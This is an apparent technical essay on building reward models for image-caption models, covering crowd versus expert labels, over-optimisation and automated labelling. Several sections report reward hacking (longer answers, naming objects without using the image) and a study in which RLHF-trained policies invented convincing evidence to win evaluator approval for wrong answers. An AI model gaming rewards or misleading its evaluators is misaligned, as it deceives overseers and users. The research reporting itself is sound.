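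A small systematic bias in the crowd labels is enough to reverse the result of the $3,000 example. After correcting for the shrinkage, the random error in estimating μ, the link between naming a colour and quality, is about 0.02 with the 10,000 crowd labels and 0.035 with the 1,000 expert labels. If the crowd also favours captions that name colours, this bias adds an error b, and the crowd's total squared error becomes 0.02² + b². The experts' estimate is better once b exceeds about 0.029. Wrongly reversing about 72 of the 10,000 crowd labels (0.7%) in favour of colour words is enough to produce a bias of that size. With a budget of $30,000, reversing 0.2% is enough, because random error shrinks as the budget grows and the bias doesn't. This calculation assumes that the experts are unbiased and covers a single weak feature, so it is only a rough guide to a whole reward model.

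The price of cheap labels probably matters less as budgets grow. Results in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024), from text classification with two possible answers, fit this pattern. With a budget of $17, one training method reached 69% accuracy when low-quality labels cost $0.01 each and 50% when they cost $0.50. With $1,025, it reached 82% and 81%, and with $4,097 it reached 86% at both prices.

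Systematic errors can go unnoticed in widely used data. When Shen and colleagues randomly flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets they tested, reward models trained on it lost only 5% to 7% of their peak accuracy. But UltraFeedback had also contained a scoring bug, and Wu reports that fixing it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. According to Wu, people found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after its release.

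If errors were purely random, extra labels would always add some information as long as fewer than half were wrong. For text, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked public pairs didn't improve on their initial reward model. These pairs had no human labels, and some may have been irrelevant or repetitive. But when the team took pairs that their checks had rejected and swapped which answer was marked as better, training on them improved the reward model at every stage. Many of the rejected pairs were evidently useful comparisons with the labels reversed.

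## Do experts' labels make better reward models than crowd workers' labels?

The $3,000 example favoured crowd labels, but its error rates for crowd workers and experts were assumptions. The best test would have both groups label the same outputs, train one reward model on each set of labels, and compare the policies that result. Nobody seems to have published this experiment for text about images. The closest substitute is a text-only study that trained classifiers instead of reward models. Other studies compare the two groups' labels without training on them, or compare datasets that differ in many other ways.

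Developers have tried both. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that researchers at the AI company Anthropic did little filtering of their crowd workers in 2022, hoping that varied data from many people would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. Specialists labeled the science, programming and multilingual tasks in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a text-only dataset of over 40,000 examples. Reward models trained on it did very well on two benchmarks, but it's unclear how much the specialists contributed because there are no crowd labels for the same examples.

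### An easy task and a hard one

Donhauser and colleagues had crowd workers, students, an expert and a language model label the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. In the easier task, annotators picked labels from fixed lists, such as "positive" and "food". In the harder task, they also marked the exact words that named the thing being reviewed. For both the crowd and student labels, three people labelled each sentence and the majority decided. The researchers then used each set of labels to train or prompt several models. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the four methods used for each task.

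| Task | Crowd workers | Students | Language model | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking from lists | 82.1 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 |
| Also marking the words | 57.0 | 61.4 | 62.5 | 65.1 |

The expert's labels were better than the crowd's by 0.6 points on the easier task and 8.1 points on the harder one, where the students closed about half of the gap.

Part of the larger gap probably comes from the study's design. Crowd workers often marked too many words or split a phrase into pieces. A label survived the vote only if a majority marked the same words, so disagreement about where a phrase ended could delete it. The expert worked alone, so lost no labels this way. The expert had also helped make the original dataset, and mostly approved its existing labels. Experienced annotators relabelled the test sentences, which came from the same dataset, so the expert probably shared more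 of their conventions about phrase boundaries than the crowd workers did.

The expert was a doctoral student experienced in this kind of annotation, so the advantage came from practice with the task rather than knowledge of restaurants. A developer can give other annotators some of that practice through training. For image descriptions, judging whether a sentence is true resembles the easier task and marking the exact wrong words resembles the harder one, so practice should matter more for finer labels.

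Agreement between annotators was a poor guide to which labels were useful. On the easier task, the students agreed much less than the crowd workers (average F1 scores of 63 and 79), largely because some students misread the instructions. Models trained on the two sets still did about equally well, perhaps because the majority vote removed many of the mistakes.

### Experts and crowd workers judging the same answers

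MultiPref is a text-only dataset of 10,461 answer pairs, each judged by two crowd workers and two experts. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had graduate degrees in the relevant field. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the pairs, and in the remaining disagreements one group called a tie.

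Chance could produce nearly the same numbers, even though they look like a large effect of expertise. Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. Suppose experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, and each person picked the better answer 65% of the time, the worse one 17% of the time and a tie 18% of the time. Any two people would then disagree 52% of the time. If two people agreed on a label and two others also agreed with each other, the two labels would differ 23% of the time and name opposite winners 10% of the time.

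Real pairs vary in difficulty, so this calculation doesn't show that the groups are the same. To show that they differ, a researcher would also need to measure how often two experts who agree with each other contradict another two who also agree.

Another of Jha's results is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. Three language models judged a sample of the same answers, and all three agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. If the groups were interchangeable, the models shouldn't consistently agree more with one. This doesn't mean the crowd was right, since the models may have learned crowd workers' preferences during training, a possibility Jha raises but doesn't test.

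Jha also ranked six language models by how often annotators preferred their answers, and the order was the same with either group's labels. Switching groups changed a model's win rate by at most 2.8 points. That could still matter in a more crowded ranking, and Jha estimates an 86% probability that at least one of ten models would change places.

Jha conjectures that reward models will reflect the disagreement over individual pairs, because they train on individual labels. But disagreements in both directions should mostly cancel, as they did in the ranking, so the reward model would reflect only consistent differences between the groups.

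Two projects trained models on MultiPref without separating experts from crowd workers. *ResponseRank* used one of the four judgements for each pair, picked at random. *RE-PO* (2025) used a version of DPO that estimated how reliable each of the 227 annotators was and gave less weight to the unreliable ones. Most annotators turned out to be reliable, and the resulting policies were better than those from ordinary DPO. Identifying unreliable annotators may help as much as hiring from a different group.

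*Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) reports that professional translators ranked machine translation systems differently from the crowd workers and researchers who usually rate them. But the translators followed a detailed rubric and the others gave a single score out of 100, so the form of the label might explain the difference.

### Checking facts in photographs

Most preference judgements mix facts with opinions. Annotators should agree more often when they only have to check whether a statement matches a picture, and they do. For the benchmark MHaluBench, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to split model outputs into short claims. Three annotators with graduate-level qualifications then judged whether each claim was hallucinated. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was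 0.822. The formula is

κ = (P − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, and P_e is the share that would agree if people labelled at random but used each label as often as they really did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

About half of the claims in MHaluBench were hallucinated, so the agreement expected by chance (P_e) is about 0.5. A kappa of 0.822 therefore means that two annotators agreed on about 91% of claims. If their errors were independent, each annotator was wrong about 5% of the time, and the majority vote of the three was wrong less than 1% of the time.

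The same agreement rate can produce a very different kappa in another dataset. If only 15% of the statements were false, as in the descriptions that Saito and colleagues collected, P_e would be 0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75, and 91% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.65. Annotators who label a better model's output can therefore seem less reliable without making more mistakes.

The kappa for MHaluBench doesn't show whether graduates are better than crowd workers, because no crowd workers labelled the same claims. The annotators also had an easier job than someone who reads a long caption, because they were given short claims to check. No published figures seem to exist on how often either group overlooks hallucinations in long captions. A developer could measure this by planting known errors in accurate captions and counting how many each group misses.

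Untrained people give usable labels for short captions. In *Quality Estimation for Image Captions Based on Large-scale Human Evaluations*, Levinboim, Thapliyal and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers whether a caption was good for its image. They collected about 600,000 yes-or-no answers on 55,000 captions, or about ten per caption. Two largely different groups of volunteers rated the same 509 captions four weeks apart. A caption's share of "yes" answers changed by only 0.015 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.212.

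Chance alone would produce about that much spread with ten votes per group. If two thirds of all volunteers like a caption, the shares who like it in two random groups of ten will differ with a standard deviation of √(2 × ⅔ × ⅓ / 10) ≈ 0.21. The two groups therefore probably applied the same standard, even though nobody had told them what a good caption was.

Levinboim and colleagues then trained models to predict the volunteers' ratings, so these were effectively reward models. They tested the models on captions that professional raters had judged for correctness and for helpfulness to someone who can't see the image. The models tended to score correct and helpful captions above the rest, although they had learned only from the volunteers' overall ratings. Those ratings were therefore a reasonable substitute for professional judgement, but the experiment didn't include a model trained on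 professional labels, which might have done better.

An older dataset of short captions has both expert and crowd labels, but it doesn't settle the question either. Experts scored its captions from 1 to 4, and crowd workers marked whether a caption described the image. *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018) lists a correlation of 0.736 between the experts' scores but no comparable figure for the crowd workers.

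For everyday photographs, training and clear instructions probably close most of the gap between crowd workers and experts. Seeing whether a leash is red takes no expertise, and an annotator mainly needs patience and a rule for unclear cases. Annotators can still overlook the same things, as the crowd workers who labelled objects in COCO apparently did, but professional knowledge wouldn't obviously help, because overlooking a small object is a failure of attention.

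### What datasets of generated images show

In the largest preference datasets, annotators choose between images generated from the same text prompt. Pick-a-Pic collected choices from about 6,400 users of a website, and HPD v2 from 57 trained annotators. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024) describes the annotators of HPD v2 and of a third dataset, ImageRewardDB, as experts. The researchers tested each dataset's reward model on all three datasets. The table shows the percentage of human choices that each model predicted correctly.

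| Reward model | Trained on labels from | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | Pick-a-Pic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PickScore | Website users (Pick-a-Pic) | 62.9 | 79.8 | 70.5 |
| HPS v2 | Trained annotators (HPD v2) | 65.7 | 83.3 | 67.4 |
| ImageReward | Annotators described as experts (ImageRewardDB) | 65.1 | 74.0 | 61.1 |

PickScore and HPS v2 each outscore the other by about three points on the dataset they were trained on. On ImageRewardDB, which neither was trained on, HPS v2 leads by 2.8 points. This is slight evidence for using trained annotators, whose labels HPS v2 learned from. But ImageReward, which also learned from trained annotators, scores 5.8 points below PickScore on HPD v2, and PickScore learned from website users.

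These gaps may have little to do with the annotators. ImageRewardDB contains 137,000 choices, compared with 851,000 in the second version of Pick-a-Pic and 798,000 in HPD v2. The datasets also use different prompts and image generators, and the reward models don't all start from the same base model.

The high scores on HPD v2 don't prove that its labels are more careful, either. Many of its pairs may contain one picture that is obviously more attractive. A model that rates how attractive a picture is, without seeing the prompt, predicted 76.8% of the choices in HPD v2 but only about 57% in each of the other two datasets. Isolating the effect of the annotators would require website users and trained annotators to label the same pairs.

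### When experts have different tastes

Professional designers often disagree about what looks good. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 designers, each with at least a year of professional experience, to choose between generated app screens in the same 600 pairs. Two designers agreed on 62.4% of pairs on average. Chance agreement would be about 50%, so kappa was (0.624 − 0.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.25.

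Peng and colleagues tested whether these disagreements were careless mistakes, which a developer could remove with a majority vote, by training models to predict individual designers' choices. A model trained on one designer's 360 choices predicted that designer's other choices better than a model trained on 7,200 choices from all 20 designers. Random mistakes can't be predicted from a person's earlier choices, so much of the disagreement must reflect stable preferences. When the researchers asked about the most contested pairs, some designers wanted dark, saturated screens and others wanted light, neutral ones. Some liked screens with few options, while others found such screens underpowered.

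*TASTE* (2026) found a similar pattern in graphic design. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two people rank items in the same order and −1 when their orders are reversed. Designers agreed with each other about as much as ordinary people agree about films, and less than HPD v2's annotators agreed about generated pictures. The level of agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether annotators are experts or whether their work is good.

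For captions, taste mostly affects what to include. People can reasonably disagree about whether a caption for the tram photograph should mention the newspaper, but not about whether the leash is red. A single overall verdict mixes annotators' tastes with their judgement of the facts. A developer can separate the two by asking one question about accuracy and another about what the caption should include, and then needs experts only if the facts are hard to see.

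The way experts give feedback can also affect how useful it is. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025), designers gave several forms of feedback on generated interfaces. Training on their sketches and direct revisions improved the model, but some other forms didn't help. The researchers suspect that the unhelpful labels were noisier. When they checked the designers' feedback themselves, they agreed most often with the revisions (76.1%) and sketches (63.6%). Asking experts only to choose between two outputs may leave much of their knowledge unused.

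Besides error and differences in taste, people also disagree because they answer questions on which they have no real opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) examined this in text datasets and found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Experts can be inconsistent too, which a developer can check by asking them the same question twice.

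### Errors that only a specialist can see

The case for paying experts is strongest for specialist images. If lay people can only guess whether an output is right, half of their labels are wrong, and under the noise formula such labels have no value, however little they cost.

In *Aligning Synthetic Medical Images with Clinical Knowledge using Human Feedback*, Sun, Butte and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on a pathologist's judgements of generated images. Their image generator, trained on 2,048 real images of bone marrow cells, produced 3,936 new ones covering 16 cell types. The pathologist marked each new image as plausible or implausible using seven criteria, including cell size, the shape of the nucleus and the texture of the material inside it.

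Some of the implausible images scored well on standard measures of realism, and someone without medical training would have little reason to reject them. For example, a band neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, should have a horseshoe-shaped nucleus, while a segmented neutrophil's nucleus should have several lobes. An image that shows the wrong nucleus can still look like a real cell.

After the researchers fine-tuned the generator with the reward model, the share of images that a pathologist called plausible rose from 21% to 75%. The 21% is oddly low, because 38% of the images labeled for training were marked plausible, and those came from the same generator before fine-tuning. The later test used 400 images, so sampling error is too small to explain the difference, and the standard for plausibility probably became stricter. A second pathologist's labels on the same images would show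 how much experts' standards vary.

In another test, which relied less on a pathologist's opinion, Sun, Butte and colleagues trained classifiers on generated images to recognise cell types, then tested them on real images.

| Images used to train the classifier | F1 score |
| --- | --- |
| Generated, no feedback | 60.3 |
| Generated, automatic feedback | 63.5 |
| Generated, pathologist's feedback | 71.8 |
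| Generated, pathologist's feedback plus real images | 75.8 |
| Real | 79.0 |

In the fourth row, the reward model also learned from real images, some paired with the wrong cell type. The automatic feedback checked only whether an image looked like the right type of cell, so it missed many of the faults the pathologist saw. Even a tenth of the pathologist's labels, covering about 390 images, had a significant effect.

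This is good evidence that an expert's labels can teach a reward model something useful, but it doesn't show that the labels had to come from an expert, because lay people didn't label the same images. With pictures and a few hours of training, lay people could probably learn to recognise a horseshoe-shaped nucleus. Finer differences in texture may be much harder to teach, since the researchers note that even experienced specialists find it difficult to tell these cells apart.

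Chest X-ray reports resemble image descriptions more closely, because both are text. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered it too expensive to have radiologists judge reports on a large scale, so they used public collections of X-rays that already came with radiologists' written reports. They used software to compare the policy's reports with the radiologists' and trained the policy on the resulting preferences.

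Full supervision is cheaper than evaluation here, the reverse of the usual case, because radiologists already write reports as part of their normal work, while every evaluation label would require extra paid time. The method still depends on expert knowledge, and it is affected by omissions in the reports. If a radiologist left out a minor finding, the software may penalise a policy that correctly mentions it.

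## What happens when a model is trained hard against a cheaply built reward?

A reward model can match human judgments of most outputs and still be a poor target for training. Its accuracy is measured on ordinary outputs, but training moves the policy towards the outputs with the highest scores. Some of those are very good, and the reward model overrates others.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

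Suppose 1 in 100 of a policy's captions ends with a confident but invented detail, and the reward model always scores these captions above the rest. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such caption, so the flaw lowers the reward model's accuracy by two points at most. But a set of 64 captions has a 1 − 0.99^64 = 47% chance of containing at least one, so best-of-64 selection would pick a caption with an invented detail nearly half the time. Reinforcement learning could teach the policy to add one to every caption.

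Purely random errors in the score do less damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, where both follow a bell curve. Each extra point of score then brings, on average,

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of true quality. If the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. It falls only if the reward model's errors get worse as the policy moves away from the outputs in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

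### How the number of labels moves the turning point

Gao and colleagues measured this fall in text-only experiments. Tracking true quality with human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. Its scores counted as true quality, and its choices between answers served as training data for smaller reward models. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the smaller models. They measured how far each policy had moved as d = √KL, and found that the gain in true quality, R, followed two simple formulas:

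best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance a policy can move before quality falls. The distance moved grows slowly with n, because d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.9 for the best of 5, 1.8 for the best of 64 and 3.2 for the best of 60,000, the largest n tested. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further.

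More labels led to higher true quality and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing, and optimising against them barely raised true quality. The average loss was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000, compared with ln 2 ≈ 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684 and no gain in true quality, so longer training did not make up for having few labels. Above 2,000, all the reward models improved with more data, but α and β changed too irregularly to predict how far each extra label moves the peak.

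The threshold of 2,000 comparisons, which would cost $600 at the $0.30 per choice that Sun and colleagues paid, comes from simulated labels with no random mistakes. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 comparisons, but at the 25% error rate in the $3,000 example, 10,000 crowd labels are only about as informative as 2,500 clean ones, barely above the threshold. The threshold may also be different for reward models that judge text about images.

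Gao and colleagues give the example of a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, the small reward model picked "A sponge". From 100 to 1,000 answers, it picked a sentence about tornadoes. Its score for the chosen answer rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the score from the large reward model, which stood in for human judgement, fell from 0.48 to −0.34. From 30,000 answers, the small model picked a sentence about potholes. The large model rated that sentence above "A sponge", so it has faults too.

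Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula that describes overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits text models trained with methods like DPO.

### A reward model that missed hallucinations

Sun and colleagues ran into over-optimisation with images when they trained LLaVA-RLHF in 2023. They started their reward model as a copy of a 13-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained it on the 10,000 crowd choices. The workers' instructions put honesty before helpfulness, but one of the published worked examples contradicts itself. There is an error listed for the first response and none for the second, yet the answer given is that the first has fewer hallucinations. If workers saw the example in that form, it may have confused some of them.

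In early experiments, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in the policy's responses. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model they built it from, which already matched text to images poorly. If a policy describes the blue leash in the tram photograph as red, a reward model built from a similar network will probably make the same mistake. A worker's vote against the red leash then can't train the reward model to recognize the leash's color, and may instead train it to respond to something irrelevant in the wording.

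The policy's responses also became longer, even though the workers had prioritized honesty. According to Sun and colleagues, longer responses tend to contain more hallucinations.

Sun and colleagues used three remedies:

- **Facts for the reward model.** For COCO photographs, the reward model reads five human-written captions along with the image and the response. For some other questions, it reads three written rationales, which explain the correct answer. It has this text both when it learns from the preferences and when it scores the policy. The policy doesn't see it, so the finished model works on images without captions.
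- **A penalty for contradicting known answers.** Of the 72,000 prompts used for reinforcement learning, 22,000 were yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions with answers on record.
- **A penalty for length**, measured in tokens.

The captions let the reward model catch some errors that it can't detect on its own. If none of the five captions mentions a cat, a response about a cat is suspicious. But short captions rarely mention details as minor as the colour of a leash, so they probably help most with the main objects.

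### What the remedies changed

The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The "human-written data" are about 122,000 question-answer pairs and image captions from three older datasets. On LLaVA-Bench, GPT-4 grades general answer quality. MMHal-Bench tests for hallucinations, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of ability.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
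| Original LLaVA | 81.0 | 1.3 | 38.7 |
| Crowd preferences only | 85.4 | 1.4 | 40.0 |
| Human-written data only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| Human-written data and preferences | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| Human-written data, preferences and remedies | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The crowd preferences alone raised the hallucination score, where higher is better, by 0.1, while the human-written data alone raised it by 0.5. When preferences were added to the written data, answers scored much better on LLaVA-Bench, but the hallucination score stayed at 1.8. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy earning reward with longer responses. The remedies raised the score by 0.3, but they weren't tested separately, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. All three versions with human-written data scored above ViGoR's 1.6.

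Reinforcement learning with the remedies made no measurable difference to how often the model hallucinated. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 67% of the supervised 7-billion-parameter model's answers and in 68% after reinforcement learning. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 55% and 57%. On 96 questions, these differences amount to one or two answers. The average score still rose, probably because it also reflects how informative an answer is. The smaller model's hallucination rate had fallen earlier, from 76% for the original LLaVA to 67%, when the researchers added the human-written data.

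The grading is open to dispute. GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing the images, relying on a reference answer and a list of objects. Sun and colleagues report that it agreed with people on 94% of the answers they checked, but Yu and colleagues found that it couldn't reliably detect hallucinations because the written information about each image was incomplete.

Sun and colleagues present one of LLaVA-RLHF's answers as an improvement, but it may contain a hallucination. The question was where a photograph was taken. The reference answer is an airport in Houston, based on a "Welcome to Houston, Texas" sign. The supervised model answered "at the Houston airport". LLaVA-RLHF named the baggage claim area of George Bush Intercontinental Airport and claimed that the sign gave the airport's name.

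The $3,000 for preferences was a small part of what this training data would have cost to make. If the 50,000 conversations used for reinforcement learning were all about different images, the reward model needed up to 250,000 captions. Even at $0.30 each, the price of one preference choice, the captions would have cost $75,000, 25 times as much as the preferences. Sun and colleagues paid nothing for them because the datasets were public. The cheap preferences therefore worked with the help of full supervision that others had already paid for, and a developer working on unusual images may not have that supervision.

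### Reward hacking in newer vision-language models

Known answers also help with newer models. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to decide whether to answer a question about an image or refuse it as unsafe. Reward hacking means raising the score by exploiting flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. The table shows the percentage of outputs that a much larger model classified as reward hacking.

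| What the reward checks | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form of the output, with a bonus for refusing | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Also keywords from a reference answer | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Also keywords about the image | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Reference answers reduced reward hacking at every size. Checking for words about the image increased it again, because policies could earn the reward by naming objects without using the image properly. A bigger policy helped, but 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were still worse after reinforcement learning with the first reward than before it. Reference answers reduced this to 26.4%.

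These rates don't predict how often a policy would exploit a reward model trained on human labels, because Yao and colleagues used only automatic rewards and designed the first one to strongly favour refusals. Still, as with LLaVA-RLHF, including facts in the reward reduced the problem without eliminating it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ContextRL that goes further than captions by giving the reward model a full reference solution.

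### When people stop noticing the errors

If a policy exploits a flaw that only the reward model has, people can see that its outputs are bad. A human weakness that the reward model has learned is worse, because the policy's outputs may then fool people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with text only, using policies that wrote programs or answered questions about long passages with an argument for each answer. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong outputs.

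| Task | What the reward was based on | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | Human judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The two simplest automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators had three minutes per question and earned $1.50 to $3 per judgement, or $30 to $60 an hour, so low pay is an unlikely explanation. They spent about as much time on the trained policies' outputs as on outputs from before the training. The trained policies invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the policies misled people far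 less often.

Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with images and a reward based on human approval. The results might be better, since raters can compare a caption with the picture. But a policy could learn to make its mistakes in places where raters seldom look.

*More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the closest work on images, reports that rewarding correct answers can leave hallucinations that are harder for people to detect. For each claim about an image, five volunteers first had 20 seconds each to judge it. A claim counted as an obvious hallucination if at least four of the five judged it correctly, and as elusive if at most two did, or if three did but took a long time. For LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 53% to 81% on questions about obvious hallucinations, and from 33% to 57% on elusive ones.

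After training, the remaining errors may be harder to catch with spot checks even if the model has not learned to deceive. Training removed 58% of the errors on obvious hallucinations but only 36% of those on elusive ones. If the test questions had the same mix as the full dataset, this difference alone would raise the elusive share of all remaining errors from 48% to 59%.

Pang and colleagues also used the volunteers' results in training, penalising wrong answers more heavily on questions that people often misjudged. This raised accuracy on elusive hallucinations from 57% to 65%. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning was 6 to 10 points for all three models they tested. The human judging takes under two minutes per claim, at five judgements of 20 seconds each, but the method also needs a correct answer for every question.

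### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs, and each round costs about as much as the last. Gao and colleagues predict that splitting the same amount of reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to true quality. Going from one round to two therefore adds as much quality as going from two to four, but at $3,000 a round, the first step costs $3,000 and the second costs $6,000.

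*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds on text, again with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimisation shrank with each round but didn't disappear, and most methods gained little after the third. Training on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training on only the newest ones. Old labels evidently keep some value, although the combined dataset was also larger. Starting each round from the original policy was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

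Fresh labels help only if annotators can see the new errors and the reward model can learn to recognise them. Sun and colleagues doubted that the reward model could do so for images, and results for text cast doubt on whether annotators can see the errors. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators misjudged 42.9% of answers before the model was trained and 58.5% afterwards. Labels that are wrong more often than right would push the next reward model in the wrong direction.

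Gentler optimisation needs no new labels. Gunjal and colleagues used best-of-64 selection, which made descriptions more truthful according to human evaluators but required generating 64 descriptions for each one kept. Optimisation can also be too gentle. When Sun and colleagues used their improved reward model only to filter LLaVA's training data, scores on LLaVA-Bench rose by less than one point, and scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a higher peak than best-of-n selection, so stopping reinforcement learning at the right time may work better than best-of-n. In their experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early.

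To find the right time, a developer could ask people to compare outputs from different stages of training. At $0.30 each, 200 comparisons cost $60, much less than a new round of training labels. But the comparisons won't reveal errors that people have stopped noticing.

A developer can also make the reward harder to exploit without buying labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) combined several text-only reward models trained on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. Together with a small KL penalty, the ensemble kept quality close to its best even in long training runs. An ensemble requires extra computing, and it can't correct a systematic error that all its reward models have learned from the same labels. Penalising length has a similar limit, because length is only one of the features a policy can exploit. In the text-only DPO experiments, a length correction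 didn't stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Adding ground truth is the only one of these remedies that gives the reward model facts it can't get from the image. It costs almost nothing when suitable captions or answers already exist. When they don't, five captions at $0.30 each cost $1.50 per image, so the $3,000 for another round of preferences would buy captions for 2,000 images. No published experiment seems to have compared the two ways of spending the money.

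## Can labels made by models and detectors replace human ones?

Human-written captions made LLaVA-RLHF's reward harder to exploit, but they cost far more than preferences when a developer has to buy them. Software can produce labels for much less. A model can judge the policy's answers, or an object detector can check whether the objects an answer mentions are in the image. A program can also make one fact in a correct caption false, so that the original is known to be the better of the two.

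| Source of the labels | What it can check | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A vision-language model as judge | Any claim that fits into a question about the image | Mistakes that the judge would make itself |
| An object detector, or a list of the objects in a photograph | Whether a named object is there, and sometimes its number or colour | Actions, most relationships and anything not on the list |
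| A caption with one fact changed | The kinds of fact that the program changes | Mistakes that the policy makes and the program doesn't imitate |

### Judging one claim at a time

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, had open vision-language models do the annotators' work. Several of these researchers had earlier collected the human corrections in RLHF-V. In the new method, the policy first writes several answers to the same prompt, with the same settings but different random seeds, so the answers have a similar style. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims. Each claim becomes a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the leash red?", which a labelling model answers from the image. The score of an answer is

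S = −(number of claims for which "no" is more probable than "yes")

and the answer with the higher score becomes the better one in a preference pair.

The score counts only errors. The tram caption with the red leash would score −1, and the shorter caption would score 0. An answer with no factual claims would also score 0, the maximum. To avoid teaching the policy to be brief, the team dropped pairs in which the better answer was too short, until the average lengths of the better and worse answers differed by less than one word.

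Splitting answers into claims made a large difference. The table compares labelling methods, with LLaVA-1.5 7B as the policy. Before training, 54.5% of the model's descriptions mentioned an object that was not in the image.

| Labels | Agreement with people | Descriptions naming an absent object after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim by claim, 34-billion-parameter open model | 96.7% | 20.6% |
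| Claim by claim, 12-billion-parameter open model | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| Whole answers, GPT-4V (existing dataset) | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| Whole answers, 34-billion-parameter open model | 66.7% | 53.1% |

The agreement figures are inflated because a label counted as correct even when people judged the two answers equally good. If people judged a third of the pairs to be ties, random labels would be correct for 1/3 + (1/2)(2/3) ≈ 66.7% of pairs. The open model's scores for whole answers may therefore have been no better than chance, which would explain why training on them achieved almost nothing.

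Because the labels were cheap, Yu and colleagues could collect new ones at the start of each of four training rounds. After the last round, people found at least one hallucination in 44.5% of the policy's answers to the 146 prompts used in RLHF-V, down from 67.1%. The labelling model's own rate was 53.4%, so the policy ended up hallucinating less often than the model that labelled its answers. In another test, a 12-billion-parameter model labelled its own answers, and its hallucination rate fell from 52.7% to 35.6%. A model can probably catch some of its own mistakes because a short question removes the influence of the surrounding text. But if it mistakes the blue leash for a red one, it will approve the error.

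Labelling for the four rounds took 48 hours on a machine with eight processors. At a hypothetical $2 per processor-hour, that would cost $768 for at most 32,000 pairs, or about 2.4 cents per pair if all of them were usable. Sun and colleagues paid people 30 cents per pair.

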